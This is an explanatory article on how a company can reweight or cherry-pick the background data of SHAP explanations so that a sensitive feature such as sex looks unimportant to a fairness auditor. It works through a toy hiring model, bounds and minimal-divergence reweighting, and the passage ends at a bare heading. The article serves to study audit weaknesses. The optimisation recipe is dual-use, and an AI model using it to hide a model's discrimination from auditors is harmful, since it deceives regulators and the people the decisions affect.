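# Manipulating the Background Data of Shapley Explanations

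## Shapley explanations and the background data they need

A Shapley explanation divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, the explanation assigns part of the shortfall to income, part to existing debts, and so on. Each input feature's share is called its attribution. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to split a team's earnings among its players. Later researchers applied it to models by treating features as the players. Its best-known form is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP is also the name of the free software library that most people use to compute these attributions.

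Organizations in lending, healthcare and public services use Shapley explanations to justify decisions and show that they comply with regulations (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). An auditor can also use them to check whether a model relies on a sensitive feature such as sex or race.

A Shapley explanation is always a comparison with a set of reference records, called the background data, which somebody has to choose. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed that a company can pick these records so that a sensitive feature looks much less important than it is, without changing the model.

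### Why a model cannot run without a feature

Most trained models have no sensible way to handle a missing input, so we can't measure what a feature contributes by simply removing it and seeing how the output changes. A model built on three inputs needs three numbers. We could train a new model without the feature, but we would then be explaining the new model, not the original.

Most models cannot handle arbitrary missing data, so the SHAP library simulates a missing feature by replacing it with the values it takes in the background data, according to the library's documentation. If the background data is a single record of zeros, a missing feature is set to zero. If it contains a thousand past applicants, the library replaces a missing income with each applicant's income in turn and averages the model's outputs.

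Calling a feature "absent" therefore has no meaning until someone supplies the background data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the term "value function" for the rule that gives the model's output when only some features are known. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of explanation methods, they call it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in the procedure.

### One record against one other

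The smallest case has one record *x* to explain and one background record *z*. The method replaces the values of *z* with those of *x*, one feature at a time, and runs the model after each replacement. The change in output when feature *i* switches is the contribution of *i* in that order. A different order can give a different contribution, because the effect of one feature may depend on which others have already switched. The local Shapley value of *i* is the mean of its contributions over every possible order.

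In symbols, let *f* be the model and *d* the number of features. Let *h*(*P*) be the output of *f* on a composite record that takes the features in the set *P* from *x* and all the others from *z*. For an ordering π, let *P*ᵢ(π) be the set of features that come before *i*. Then

$$\phi_i(f,x,z)=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[h\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-h\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

A small hiring model shows the formula at work. It has three features, each 0 or 1: sex *s* (1 for men), qualification *q*, and referral *r*, meaning that a current employee recommended the applicant. The output is

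$$f = 0.2 + 0.4q + 0.4sr$$

A qualification adds 0.4 to anyone's output. A referral also adds 0.4, but only for men, so the model discriminates. The output to explain is 0.2, for a woman with neither (*s* = *q* = *r* = 0).

The first record to compare her with is A, a qualified man without a referral (*s* = 1, *q* = 1, *r* = 0). His output is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Neither has a referral, so the term 0.4*sr* is zero in every composite record, and switching sex from 1 to 0 never changes the output. Switching the qualification lowers the output by 0.4 in all six orders. The attributions against A are therefore 0 for sex, −0.4 for qualification and 0 for referral.

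Record B is a man with a referral but no qualification (*s* = 1, *q* = 0, *r* = 1). His output is also 0.6, this time because of the referral. Now the order matters:

| Order of switching | Change at *s* | Change at *q* | Change at *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, *q*, *r* | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *s*, *r*, *q* | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *q*, *s*, *r* | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *q*, *r*, *s* | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| *r*, *s*, *q* | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
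| *r*, *q*, *s* | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Mean** | **−0.2** | **0** | **−0.2** |

The 0.4 bonus applies only to a man with a referral. Switching either gender or referral removes it, so whichever is switched first is assigned the whole loss and the other none. Each is switched before the other in three of the six orders, so they share the loss equally, at 0.2 each.

Both comparisons use the same applicant and model, and A and B have the same output, yet sex receives an attribution of 0 against A and −0.2 against B.

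### What the attributions add up to

In both cases the three attributions sum to −0.4, which is the applicant's 0.2 minus the background record's 0.6. This is the efficiency property:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(f,x,z)=f(x)-f(z)$$

It holds for any model and any pair of records. Within one order, the steps lead all the way from *z* to *x*, so the changes add up to the total difference. Averaging over orders doesn't change that total.

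Efficiency is one of four properties, or axioms, and Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the total that satisfies them all. Symmetry requires that two features with interchangeable effects get equal shares, as sex and referral do against B. The dummy axiom requires that a feature that never changes anything gets zero, as qualification does against B. Additivity requires that if we add two games together, their attributions add too.

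The theorem fixes the division only for a given game, and the game includes the rule for filling in absent features. It therefore doesn't prove that the Shapley explanation is the uniquely correct one, though people sometimes take it as proof. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about the later theorem by Lundberg and Lee, which leaves the choice of value function open. The comparisons with A and with B are two different games, and each has its own unique answer.

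### Many records on each side

An auditor usually wants to know about a model's treatment of a whole group, and one background record would be an arbitrary yardstick. So there are typically many records on both sides. The records whose outputs need explaining are the foreground data. Laberge and colleagues define the global Shapley value as the average of the local values over both sets:

$$\Phi_i(f,\mathcal F,\mathcal B)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal F,\;z\sim\mathcal B}\big[\phi_i(f,x,z)\big]$$

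Here *x* is a random draw from the foreground 𝓕 and *z* is an independent draw from the background 𝓑. Efficiency also holds for the averages, so the global attributions sum to the average output in the foreground minus the average output in the background. If the foreground is all the women in a dataset and the background is all the men, the attributions divide the difference between the two groups' average outputs among the features.

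If the foreground is the one applicant and the background is equal parts A and B, the attributions are −0.1 for sex, −0.2 for qualification and −0.1 for referral, which again total −0.4. Changing the proportions of A and B would change the attribution for sex.

Averaging finished explanations over the background gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs first and then computing Shapley values, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves. Averaging the background records themselves into one typical record and comparing with that does not work in general, though it does for linear models. For these, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the attribution as βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its difference from the background mean, so the background matters only through its means. When features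 interact, as sex and referral do here, it also matters which values occur together in the same record.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, complains that analysts often choose the background for convenience, without asking which comparison they want to make. They may use the full training sample, a random part of it or a few cluster centers. Checking efficiency cannot reveal a poor choice, because efficiency holds for every background.

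### Interventional and conditional values

All of the above fills in absent features in one particular way: it copies them from a background record and ignores whether they fit with the features that stay. The results are interventional Shapley values (some authors call them marginal). The alternative is to fill in only values that are likely given the features that stay, which produces conditional, or observational, values. For a set *S* of known features the two value functions are

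$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal B}\big[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

where *S̄* is the set of absent features. The two agree when the features are independent of one another. Real features seldom are.

Computing interventional Shapley values can mean running the model on impossible inputs. If an applicant is 19 and a background record shows thirty years of work experience, the method can create a 19-year-old with thirty years of experience and run the model on that. The model was not trained on such people, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that attributions computed this way may mislead when features are highly correlated.

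Conditional values avoid the impossible applicants but are harder to calculate. They require the average output among records with the applicant's own sex, *s* = 0, and the toy background has no such records because both A and B are men. Larger datasets have a milder form of this problem, because few records match on several features at the same time. In practice one has to estimate the conditional distribution, which is usually unknown, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). That means building a second model, with its own errors, to explain the first.

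Conditional values can also be nonzero for a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues showed this with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The interventional attribution of body mass index was zero, as it should be for an input the model never receives, but its conditional attribution was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use.

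Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Chen and colleagues argue that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, and they ran an experiment to support each claim. With real loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to the average one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, for the kind of model they used, the interventional attribution is exactly the change one gets by setting a feature to its average, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to do better. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a sparse linear model on this data and found that the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

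Interventional Shapley values are the natural choice for an auditor who asks whether a model itself uses sex, because they give zero to any feature the model ignores. An auditor who worries that other features are standing in for sex has reason to look at conditional values too, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

Most methods in the SHAP library compute interventional values, so users usually get these by default. Laberge and colleagues designed their attack for interventional values for this reason. The main exception concerns TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees. If the user supplies no background data, TreeSHAP instead uses counts of how many training records went down each branch of the trees, according to the current SHAP documentation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*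 (2026) describes recent releases of TreeSHAP as interventional by default, but that is true only when the user supplies background data.

### Why the software takes a sample

The whole dataset would be the obvious background for most purposes, but computing time is an obstacle. With *d* features there are 2^*d* ways to mix two records, so ten features give 1,024 composite records for each pair. For one credit dataset with ten features, Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 records against a background of only 100. This required roughly 920 million composites and took about 24 hours on one data-center graphics processor. With a background of 36,000 records, the same method would take about a year. TreeSHAP is far quicker, but its running time still grows in proportion to the size of the background.

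So programs estimate the average from a sample. The usual procedure for global values, as Laberge and colleagues describe it, is to draw *M* records at random from the foreground and *M* from the background, compute the local values for all *M*² pairs, and take the mean. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of *M*, so halving it takes four times as many records on each side. The sample size needed depends on the data and the model. In *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted signal in a camera on the Hubble Space Telescope, the researchers settled on 250 records because using more took a lot of computing time and didn't make the results more reliable.

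Many users never make this decision because the library has a default. When Laberge and colleagues examined the code, two of the library's main programs cut any background of more than 100 records down to 100, drawn uniformly at random. The current SHAP documentation still lists a default maximum of 100 samples for its standard way of filling in table data, though users can raise it. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record one related change, in version 0.52.0 of May 28, which made the library log a message when it cuts the background down. The message is logged at the "INFO" level, which Python hides by default. The notes for the SHAP 0.53.0 release candidate list no change to the sampling.

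For larger problems, the documentation also suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the data with k-means clustering, which replaces many records with a few cluster centers. Hwang and colleagues object that this no longer estimates the same quantity. A random sample approximates the comparison with the full dataset, while the cluster centers define a new background and therefore a new comparison.

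Someone who passes in 40,000 background records and keeps the default settings gets attributions relative to 100 of them, and a different 100 could give somewhat different values.

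## How the background determines the attribution

In the hiring model, the attribution of sex against equal parts of A and B (−0.1) is halfway between its values against each alone (0 and −0.2). For any model, if the explained records stay fixed, a feature's interventional attribution is the average of its attributions against the individual background records, weighted by each record's share of the background. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the attribution, as long as the individual attributions differ.

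### A weighted average

Let *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ be the background records and let ωⱼ be the weight of record *z*ⱼ. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. In the global Shapley value, we can take the average over the foreground first. For the sensitive feature *s* this gives one number per background record:

$$\psi_j=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal F}\big[\phi_s(f,x,z_j)\big]$$

This is the per-record attribution, the value that *s* would get if *z*ⱼ were the whole background. Averaging over the background then gives

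$$\Phi_s(\omega)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\omega_j\,\psi_j$$

The per-record attributions ψⱼ depend on the model and the foreground but not on the weights, so the overall attribution is linear in the weights. Moving one percentage point of weight from one record to another changes the overall attribution by a hundredth of the difference between the two records' attributions, however the remaining weight is distributed.

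Merrick and Taly (2019) proved this result in *The Explanation Game* for a single explained record and any distribution of reference records. Laberge and colleagues proved the version that matters for manipulation, in which a company draws its background sample with weights ω and the estimated attribution converges to the weighted sum above as the sample grows.

Unequal weights are not suspicious in themselves. Hwang and colleagues note that when users summarize their data with k-means, SHAP's KernelSHAP method weights each cluster center according to its cluster.

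Even without manipulation, methods can also disagree widely because they weight the reference data differently. Merrick and Taly considered a moving company whose model recommends only men who are good lifters. They explained its output of 1 for such a man with several existing methods, three of which differ only in how they weight the possible reference applicants. KernelSHAP uses the frequencies in the data, QII draws each feature separately, and IME treats every combination of feature values as equally likely. The per-record attributions in the table follow from the definition, and their weighted averages match the published attributions.

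| Reference applicant | Attribution of "male" | Weight in KernelSHAP | Weight in QII | Weight in IME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.05** | **0.075** | **0.375** |

The largest attribution is more than seven times the smallest, for the same model and the same man.

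Conditional Shapley values are not linear in the weights. They average only over records that match on the known features and divide by the total weight of those records, so the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Merrick and Taly point out that their formula can't express conditional values, and the limits below don't apply to them either.

### How far the attribution can move

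The two limits in this part are elementary consequences of the weighted average, not published theorems about Shapley values. The first is that an average cannot lie outside the values it averages:

$$\min_j\psi_j\;\le\;\Phi_s(\omega)\;\le\;\max_j\psi_j$$

If every per-record attribution of sex is −0.05 or lower, no weighting of those records can raise the total above −0.05. To reach exactly zero, a company needs either a record with an attribution of zero or records with attributions of both signs.

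Mixed signs occur in real data even when nobody has manipulated it. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and explained one prediction of 210 rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any feature, in absolute value, against more than 60% of the individual reference records. The average was small because large positive and negative values canceled out.

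*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) treats the data distribution as partly unknown and computes an interval containing every value a feature's attribution could take. It assumes the features are independent, so only their individual frequencies can vary, whereas reweighting real records can also change which values occur together.

The second limit concerns how much of the weight has to move. The total variation distance between old weights ω and new weights ω′ is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the share of the total weight that has changed places:

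$$d_{TV}(\omega,\omega')=\tfrac12\sum_j|\omega'_j-\omega_j|$$

The change in the attribution then satisfies

$$|\Phi_s(\omega')-\Phi_s(\omega)|\;\le\;\big(\max_j\psi_j-\min_j\psi_j\big)\,d_{TV}(\omega,\omega')$$

To prove this, we separate the records that gain weight from those that lose it. The weights sum to 1 both before and after the change, so the total gain equals the total loss, and each equals the distance *d*. The gains add at most *d* times the largest per-record attribution, and the losses remove at least *d* times the smallest. The attribution therefore rises by at most *d* times the range. By the same argument with the roles reversed, it falls by at most the same amount. The bound is exact when all the moved weight goes from records at one end of the range to records at the other.

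The bound also gives the minimum weight a company must move to shift an attribution by a given amount. To shift it by 0.08 when the per-record values span 0.2, the company must move at least 40% of the weight. If the values span 2, 4% may be enough.

The closest published result concerns partial dependence, the model's average output when one feature is held at a chosen value and the others vary as in the data. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* that changing the data moves this average by at most 2*B* times the total variation distance, where *B* is the model's largest absolute output. For outputs between 0 and 1, this bound is twice the distance. The range argument above gives half that bound for partial dependence, because the averaged outputs span at most 1. For Shapley values it gives a bound of twice the distance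 in the worst case, since a per-record attribution can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

### The hiring example with new weights

Suppose the company has 1,000 male applicants, 500 like A (qualified, no referral) and 500 like B (referral, not qualified). The applicant being explained is still the woman who has neither the qualification nor a referral. The company now draws a background sample in which 90% of the records are like A and 10% are like B. The attribution of sex becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02.

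| | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of sex | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Attribution of qualification | −0.2 | −0.36 |
| Attribution of referral | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Total | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average output in the background | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Background men with a referral | 50% | 10% |
| Background men with a qualification | 50% | 90% |

The attribution of sex has shrunk by 80%, although the model and the records are unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.4 and the range is 0.2, so the bound on the change is 0.08, which this reweighting reaches.

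The attributions must still sum to −0.4 by the efficiency property, so any part of the shortfall no longer attributed to sex and referral is attributed to qualification instead. The new explanation attributes 90% of the woman's shortfall to her lack of a qualification, which appears to be a legitimate reason not to hire her.

Every man in the background has an output of 0.6 under both weightings, so no test on outputs can detect the change. A check of the input features could detect it, because the share of men with a referral has fallen from 50% to 10%.

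Manipulation is easy for the company in this example because A and B have equal outputs. A broader background could also include C, men with both a qualification and a referral (output 1.0), and D, men with neither (output 0.2), with each of the four kinds making up a quarter. The per-record attribution of sex is then −0.2 against B and C, who have referrals, and 0 against A and D. The average over this original background is still −0.1. If the company must keep the distribution of outputs exactly the same, it can only replace Bs with As, since no other kinds share an output. Replacing every B halves the average to −0.05, the largest reduction possible under this constraint.

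The same reasoning works for any dataset. At each output level, the company moves all the weight to the records whose per-record attribution suits it best. How much it can gain depends on how much these attributions vary among records with the same output. In real data, few records have exactly the same output, so the published reweighting algorithm allows small changes in the outputs and penalizes larger ones.

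### Why the manipulation needs interactions

Suppose that *s* does not interact with the other features, so that the model is a sum of one part that depends on *s* and another that depends on everything else:

$$f(x)=g(x_s)+h(x_{\text{rest}})$$

Switching *s* from the background value to the foreground value then changes the output by *g*(*x*ₛ) − *g*(*z*ₛ), whichever features have already switched. If the foreground contains only women (*s* = 0) and the background only men (*s* = 1), this difference is *g*(0) − *g*(1) for every pair of records. The per-record attributions are therefore all equal, and reweighting cannot change the attribution of *s*. This too follows from a short derivation. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) observe more broadly in *GRANITE* that different explanation methods agree when a model has no interactions and its features are independent.

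The protection depends on *s* being constant within each group. In an additive model, reweighting can still change the attributions of features that vary in the background. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows this with a simple linear model, whose attributions change drastically when the background goes from a single record of zeros to 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10.

A background that includes both men and women can reveal a model's use of sex. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) explains the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man. Compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of his high risk. Compared with men over 60, neither mattered. Changing the background was legitimate here, since a doctor may well prefer the second comparison. But a company could remove the attribution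 of sex from any model by filling the background with people of the applicant's own sex.

The model must also be additive on the scale the auditor explains. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability. Suppose being male adds 1 to the log-odds. This raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 98.2% probability only to 99.3%. An auditor who explains probabilities will therefore find that the attribution for sex varies between records, even though the formula contains no interaction term.

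In the hiring model, the interaction is the term 0.4*sr*. When a woman is compared with a man, switching sex before referral removes 0.4 if *he* has a referral, and switching it after referral removes 0.4 if *she* has one. Each happens in half of the orders. The attribution of sex is therefore

$$\Phi_s=-0.2\,(\bar r_{\mathcal F}+\bar r_{\mathcal B})$$

where the two averages are the shares of people with a referral in the foreground and in the background. For the single applicant without a referral, the first share is zero. That is why the company could get so close to zero by changing the background.

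If half the women and half the men had referrals, the honest value would be −0.2, and removing every referred man from the background would only bring it to −0.1. The remaining −0.1 comes from the women's own referrals, which someone who controls only the background cannot change. A direct bonus for men, such as an extra 0.1*s* in the formula, would also contribute −0.1 under any weighting of the background.

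Baniecki and colleagues give an even purer example of a feature whose measured effect depends on another feature's distribution. Their model has two inputs and outputs 1 when both have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence at any positive value of the first input is the probability that the second input is positive, so shifting the second input's distribution can move the partial dependence anywhere from 0 to 1.

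Interactions can also disappear when we look at part of the data. Herbinger and colleagues divide the records into regions where interactions are as small as possible and explain each region separately. In the hiring model, dividing by referral removes them. Among applicants with a referral, sex has an attribution of −0.4 for every woman compared with every man, and among applicants without one, its attribution is 0. Reweighting within either region changes neither figure.

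### The smallest reweighting that reaches a target

A company may have a target attribution in mind and want to change the background as little as possible. One measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for new weights ω and original weights ω⁰ is

$$D_{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega^0)=\sum_j\omega_j\ln\frac{\omega_j}{\omega^0_j}$$

It measures how much evidence an average record from the new distribution gives that the record didn't come from the old one. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

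*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theorem about this kind of problem. The theorem applies to *n* equally weighted records and any numerical quantity defined for each record. Among all distributions that give this quantity a chosen average *t*, exactly one has the smallest divergence from the original, and its weights are exponential. *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2018) covers the case of a single input variable, where *t* must lie strictly between the variable's smallest and largest values.

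Lafargue and colleagues use the theorem to manipulate disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. They don't apply it to Shapley values, but because the attribution is an average of per-record attributions, we can put ψⱼ in the place of the general quantity. The weights that reach the target *t* are then

$$\omega_j=\frac{e^{\xi\psi_j}}{\sum_k e^{\xi\psi_k}}$$

where ξ is the one number that makes the weighted average equal *t*. To bring a negative attribution closer to zero, ξ has to be positive, which shrinks the weights of the records with the most negative attributions. Records with equal attributions keep equal weights.

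In the example with A and B, the target is −0.02 and the per-record attributions are 0 and −0.2. An A record must weigh nine times as much as a B record, so *e*^(0.2ξ) = 9 and ξ is about 11. Each of the 500 A records gets 1.8 times its original weight, and each B record gets a fifth. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37\text{ nats}$$

Ten records from the manipulated background would on average give 3.7 nats of evidence that the weights are not equal to someone who can see whether each man has a referral, but none to someone who sees only the outputs. 3.7 nats corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1.

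Smaller manipulations require disproportionately less divergence. For small shifts in the attribution, the divergence is approximately the square of the shift, divided by twice the variance of the per-record attributions. Cutting the attribution of sex by 40% instead of 80% takes weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gives a divergence of 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of that for the 80% cut.

The theorem also covers several targets at once, which matters if the company wants to keep the average output the same. For the background with all four kinds of men, targeting only an attribution of −0.02 gives weights of 45% each for A and D and 5% each for B and C. The divergence is again 0.37 nats, but the average output falls from 0.6 to 0.44, which changes the gap that the explanation divides.

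If the company also keeps the average output at 0.6, the weights become 81% for A, 9% each for C and D, and 1% for B. The divergence doubles to 0.74 nats, and 82% of the background men now have an output of exactly 0.6, up from 50%. Preserving the average is much easier than preserving the whole distribution, which would limit the company to −0.05 in this background.

### Random error in an honest estimate

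Even an honest company would not report exactly −0.1, because it uses a sample. With *M* records drawn at random from each side, the standard error of the estimated attribution is approximately

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\mathcal F}^2+\sigma_{\mathcal B}^2}{M}}$$

Here σ²_𝓑 is the variance of the per-record attributions across the background, and σ²_𝓕 is the corresponding variance across the foreground after averaging each explained record's attribution over the background. The estimate is roughly normally distributed in large samples, so about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The formula follows from a general theorem that Laberge and colleagues cite in their appendix. Their version for equal sample sizes has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which does not follow from the theorem and halves the apparent error.

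Because only one applicant is explained, the foreground adds no variance. Half of the per-record attributions are 0 and half are −0.2, so their standard deviation is 0.1. With 100 background records, the standard error is 0.01, and estimates from honestly drawn samples will mostly fall between −0.12 and −0.08. With 400 records, the standard error would be 0.005.

A manipulated value of −0.02 is eight standard errors away from the true value. An honest sample of 100 would need to contain at most ten B records to reach it, which has a probability of about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. Redrawing samples until one gives the desired value is therefore hopeless for a cut of this size, as Laberge and colleagues also argue. It is practical for a cut of 20%, because about one honest sample in 35 has 40 or fewer B records and gives a value of −0.08 or closer to zero.

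Real attributions can be much noisier than in this example. For the bike rental prediction, Merrick and Taly computed confidence intervals from the spread of the per-record attributions. With 100 reference records, the 95% interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The first interval implies that the per-record attributions had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, compared with an average of 3.

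Confidence intervals don't protect against a biased sample, because they assume random draws from the right distribution. An auditor who receives 90 A records and 10 B records will calculate an attribution of −0.02 with an interval from about −0.03 to −0.01. This interval is narrower than the one an unbiased sample would give, and it excludes the true value of −0.1.

The spread of the per-record attributions determines both the sampling error of an honest background sample and how easily manipulation can be detected. Together, the two approximations imply that shifting the attribution by *k* standard errors produces about *k*²/2 nats of evidence over the whole sample, whatever its size. A shift of two standard errors produces about 2 nats, which corresponds to odds of only 7 to 1 even for someone who sees every relevant feature. A larger sample makes such a shift smaller, because the standard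 error shrinks, but no easier to detect.

### Other attribution methods

Switching to another explanation method doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that Shapley values and several alternatives are all linear combinations of the model's average outputs with different sets of features present. One alternative, leave-one-out, measures how the output changes when a single feature is removed. If values for absent features are drawn from the background regardless of the features kept, those average outputs are linear in the background weights, and so are the attributions. The paper derives limits on how far attributions move when the explained input or the model changes, but does not treat changes to the background.

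Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, has the same weakness. It moves in a straight line from a reference record *z* to the explained record *x* and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way:

$$IG_i(x,z)=(x_i-z_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z+\alpha(x-z)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model multiplies two inputs. For the point (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½. For the reference (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model outputs 0 at both references, so the attributions sum to 1 in both cases.

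Users can average integrated gradients over many references instead of using one. That average is also a weighted sum of per-record values, so the same range and distance limits apply. In the hiring model, if we let the three features take values between 0 and 1, integrated gradients gives sex an attribution of 0 against A and −0.2 against B, the same as its Shapley values. Weighting A by 0.9 and B by 0.1 again changes the average attribution from −0.1 to −0.02.

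## Who controls the background data in an audit

Reweighting the background data is only useful to a company that can choose the records. Laberge and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit in which the auditor agrees to let the company choose them, after a series of requests and replies that each sound reasonable.

### The audit step by step

The company has a private dataset and wants to deploy a model. The model gives each person an output between 0 and 1 and should not discriminate explicitly by a sensitive feature, here sex. For the hiring model, suppose the data contains the same 1,000 men as before, half like A (qualified, no referral) and half like B (referral, not qualified), and 1,000 women who are neither qualified nor referred.

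The auditor first asks for the model's output for every person, separated by sex. The company agrees, because this reveals nobody's other features and nothing about how the model works. The auditor then subtracts the men's average output from the women's to get the demographic parity gap, here 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The attack works equally well with other fairness measures, as long as they are differences between two groups' average outputs.

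The auditor now doubts that the company should deploy the model. The company replies, fairly, that a gap in outcomes doesn't prove that the model uses sex, since men may have more of some feature that is a legitimate ground for the decision. If a job involves heavy lifting, a model that uses only strength will favor men. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with two models that are perfectly accurate on the same data and favor the same group. The sensitive feature has an attribution of −1 in one model and 0 in the other, where the disparity comes entirely from a correlated feature.

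To check the company's claim, the auditor decides to compute global Shapley values, with the women as the foreground and the men as the background. By the efficiency property, the attributions will add up to the gap. A large negative attribution for sex would mean that the model explicitly relies on sex, and the company could not deploy it. If the attribution were small, the company could still argue that acceptable features explain the gap.

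The auditor needs complete records for this, and permission to run the model on any input. The company has privacy concerns about sharing everyone's records, and the full calculation would take too long. The two sides therefore agree that the company will send the records of *M* women and *M* men.

Before sending any data, the company runs the analysis on random samples and finds that sex has a large negative attribution. It then looks for a set of men that will bring the attribution closer to zero. In our example, it sends 100 women, 90 men like A and 10 men like B, which shrinks the attribution of sex from about −0.1 to −0.02.

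The company samples the women honestly. Laberge and colleagues leave manipulating both samples to future work, because the attribution would then depend on products of two sets of weights, which would make the optimization harder.

Privacy and cost are good reasons to share only a few records, but they don't justify letting the company choose which ones. The attack depends on the company making that choice.

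### What each side knows

| | Company | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and model output | Knows them for everyone | Knows them for everyone |
| Other features | Knows them for everyone | Knows them only for the people in the samples |
| The model | Owns it | Can run it on any input but not look inside |
| Groups to compare | Accepts the auditor's choice | Chooses women and men |
| Members of each sample | Chooses them | Accepts them |
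| Goal | Permission to deploy | To learn whether the model uses sex |

The auditor fixes the groups, so the company has to send men and can't remove the attribution of sex by filling the background with women. But the company can compute the per-record attribution of every man in the dataset before choosing which ones to send. The auditor can compute these values only for the men it receives, and it doesn't know how typical those men are. It sees that 10% of the men in the sample have referrals, but not that the true figure is 50%.

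The auditor has one way to check the sample. It holds everyone's outputs, so it can test whether those of the sampled men look like a random draw. The company knows this, so it has to choose men with suitable attributions and ordinary outputs, which is easy in the example because all the men have the same output. In their presentation of the work, Laberge and colleagues conclude that auditors can't get around the attack unless they see at least some of the other features in the company's dataset.

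### Why a reproducible explanation can mislead

Earlier research had shown that companies could falsify attributions, for example by tampering with the algorithm that computes them. An auditor could respond by demanding supporting evidence, such as the data used to compute the attributions. Laberge and colleagues aimed to show that a company can fake this evidence too. In their scenario, the auditor runs the standard SHAP library on the supplied records and gets the same attributions that the company reported, because those attributions are correct for those records.

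Repeating the calculation on the same 100 men would expose invented numbers or altered software. But it wouldn't show how the men were chosen, so it couldn't expose the company's false claim that they are a random sample.

### A supervisor with the full dataset

Lafargue and colleagues describe an audit with three parties. The audited company holds the full dataset and discloses only part of it, for what they call "regulatory or sovereignty reasons". The auditor calculates a prescribed fairness measure from that part alone. A supervisory authority, such as the French banking supervisor ACPR or a court-appointed expert, oversees both and can demand the full dataset.

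In this version, the company wants to fake the outcome measure itself, usually by raising the disparate impact ratio to 0.8, a common regulatory threshold. It can do this because the auditor never sees the complete outputs. In the audit of Laberge and colleagues, the auditor has all the outputs from the start, so the company can't hide the gap and can only change how the explanation divides it among the features.

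The company is liable if the model is unfair, and separately liable if the sample of records it submitted doesn't allow the auditor to evaluate the model's fairness. So even after the auditor has approved the model, the company has to worry about the authority's statistical tests of whether the sample is representative.

An authority with the full data has little need for the company's sample to learn about the model. It can compute the fairness measure on everyone, or compute Shapley values with its own random background. In the hiring example, it would notice at once that referred men are missing from the sample. The sample then matters mainly as evidence of what the company did. But the authority can see only the sampled records, not the distribution the company drew them from, so it has to infer manipulation from those records.

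All this protection depends on the authority getting involved. Lafargue and colleagues say it "may intervene" in regulatory reviews or court proceedings. If it doesn't, the auditor has no complete list of outputs to compare with the sample, and so is in a weaker position than in the two-party audit.

### Attacks on the model, its outputs and its features

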